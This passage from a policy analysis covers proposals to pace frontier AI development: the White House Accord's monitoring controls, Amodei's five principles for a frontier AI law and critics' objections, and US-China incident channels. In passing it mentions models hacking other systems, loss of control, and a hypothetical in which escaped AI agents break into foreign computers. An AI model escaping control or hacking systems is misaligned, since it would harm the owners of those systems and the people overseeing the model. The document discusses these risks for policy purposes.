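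Congress could go further and create a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. It passed a similar law for joint research ventures in 1984. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that register a venture with the government are liable only for actual damages instead of triple. A pause is not joint research, so protecting one would require a new law. Felstead wants any such protection to be too narrow for companies to use as cover for ordinary collusion.

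He considers a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. In June, he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon, but the prospects have improved since then. The three bills before Congress in December would each let the government block dangerous models, and Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. President Trump could still veto a bill.

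### The White House Accord

So far, the administration has preferred promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

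- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

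The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. For now, the Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

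CNA (2026) reported that administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a separate government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at about the same time.

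The external auditors may be in a slightly stronger position than the embedded evaluators, because they will report to a board committee as well as to managers. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and its rivals would struggle to compare two favourable reports.

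The Accord also does not limit speed, so a developer could keep every promise in it while racing as fast as its controls allowed. A company that broke its promises would face no penalty under the Accord, although investors might sue if it had falsely told them that it complied. Trump's signature does not change the Sherman Act. If the companies used their regular meetings about standards to discuss release dates, they would run the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

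### Rules that already bind developers

Some binding laws already apply to the leading AI developers. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that offers its models there, wherever it is based. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or order a model off the European market. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to publish safety frameworks and assessments of their models' capabilities and risks. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of the estimated cost of the leading training run in 2025. These laws mainly govern how developers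 manage and disclose risks, and none limits how fast capabilities may advance.

The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge them in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. He also told officials to deny some broadband funding to states with laws the administration considered onerous.

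### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a frontier AI law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, sets them out in some detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, rather than only before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
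3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. Developers would have to observe the waiting period of 60 to 90 days described earlier, which an agency could lengthen.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety measures required at each one. It would block models that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if they posed no imminent danger.

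The fifth element would come closest to enforced pacing. A fine deters racing only if it exceeds what the developer gains, which a regulator can only estimate, but an agency that can block a model doesn't need that estimate. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power. However, the agency would have to judge a model's capabilities, which is harder than counting chips.

Mowshowitz quotes two further conditions from Amodei and strongly agrees with both. States would be free to go beyond the federal law in most areas, and companies that complied with it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

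### Would the law be strong enough?

Several critics think these rules would permit too much. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), argues that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

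Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, case-by-case approval could give companies an official endorsement for models that nobody understands. METR's difficulty in measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research supports this worry. A regulator could set its thresholds low in response, but it would then block some safe models, and companies would press it to be less strict.

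Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The draft would have ruled out most of Amodei's fifth principle. Amodei has since promised to make these principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it publicly, which would be better evidence of its position than another essay.

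### Would it protect incumbents or empower officials?

Le Pogam shares Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that regulations only companies with large legal departments can afford to follow would let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out.

This criticism fits the principles on audits and risk reports better than it fits the fifth principle. Audits and reports cost roughly the same however much a company sells. If they cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 5 percent for one with sales of $1 billion. The fifth principle would help followers catch up, because the agency would block the most capable models first, so a leader that wanted protection from competitors would do better to oppose it while supporting audits and reports.

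Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air replies that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists defined a frontier model as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although today's largest training runs use about 10<sup>27</sup>. California and New York set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A training run on the 100,000-chip cluster described in the section on checking rivals would reach the lower threshold in about three days and the higher one in about a month. The lower threshold would therefore cover many companies well behind the frontier. Congress could raise it without giving up any of the five principles.

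Hot Air also argues that the likely evaluators come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders. It offers no good evidence for its claim that Anthropic controls them. But few people outside the developers have the necessary expertise, so a licensing agency would have to choose from a small, closely connected group. Government evaluators would depend less on the industry, if the government could recruit them.

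Le Pogam also worries about unchecked officials, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives that worry some support. An administration that disliked a company could call its next model dangerous. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process for blocking a model. Published thresholds and quick court appeals would make abuse harder, although a court might defer to officials who cited secret national security evidence.

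### Would it hand the lead to China?

American law can reach Chinese developers only through what they sell or buy in the United States. Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would bind American companies while Chinese ones kept releasing new models, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index. The gap looks much larger on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi trailed the leading Claude model by 18 points in November.

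A regulator could ban unapproved Chinese models from the American market. A ban would be costly, because many American businesses rely on Chinese open-weight models that are up to 30 times cheaper. It also wouldn't stop people elsewhere from using them, or Chinese developers from training better ones.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. That may be enough for a short delay, but an open-ended limit would eventually use up the lead unless China adopted one too.

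### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

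If escaped American agents broke into Chinese computers, Washington could use such a channel to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack, though Beijing might not believe it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash.

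Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump then announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

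The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. A social media account linked to Chinese state television, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), had listed shared definitions of major risks and rules for reporting incidents among the likely subjects. In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent insisted that American developers must keep their lead, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions two days before the leaders met. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

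### Parallel laws instead of a treaty

Each country could limit its own developers without signing a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation rather than wait for international coordination. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already work similarly, with each government applying the group's shared guidelines through its own national laws.

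Parallel laws would reduce the number of parties that have to trust one another. If each government controlled its own developers, a game among ten companies would become a game between two states, and restraint could survive even if violations took much longer to detect. The US government would then need to know whether the Chinese government was enforcing its rules, rather than what each Chinese company was doing.

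Each government could still find it difficult to learn whether the other was restraining its developers. Congress has to debate and repeal laws in public, which would give Beijing some warning that American restraint was about to end, but Chinese officials can change a company's instructions privately. Either government could also quietly exempt a military project or stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. Parallel laws could therefore replace a treaty's enforcement within each country, but not its inspections. Both governments would also have to prefer mutual restraint to racing, since neither could take the other to court.

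A law could protect against some of this by making its strictest limits conditional. For example, Congress could require a 14-day waiting period immediately and let the regulator extend it to 90 days once China had adopted a similar rule that American officials could check. China could do the same. The United States would give up little by moving first, and Beijing would have a reason to follow if it wanted American developers to slow down. According to Hot Air, China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so officials in both countries have some reason to want the limit.

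Incident reporting would be easier to start with. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but Congress has not passed a national equivalent, so the federal government could learn of an American developer's accident from the Chinese government.
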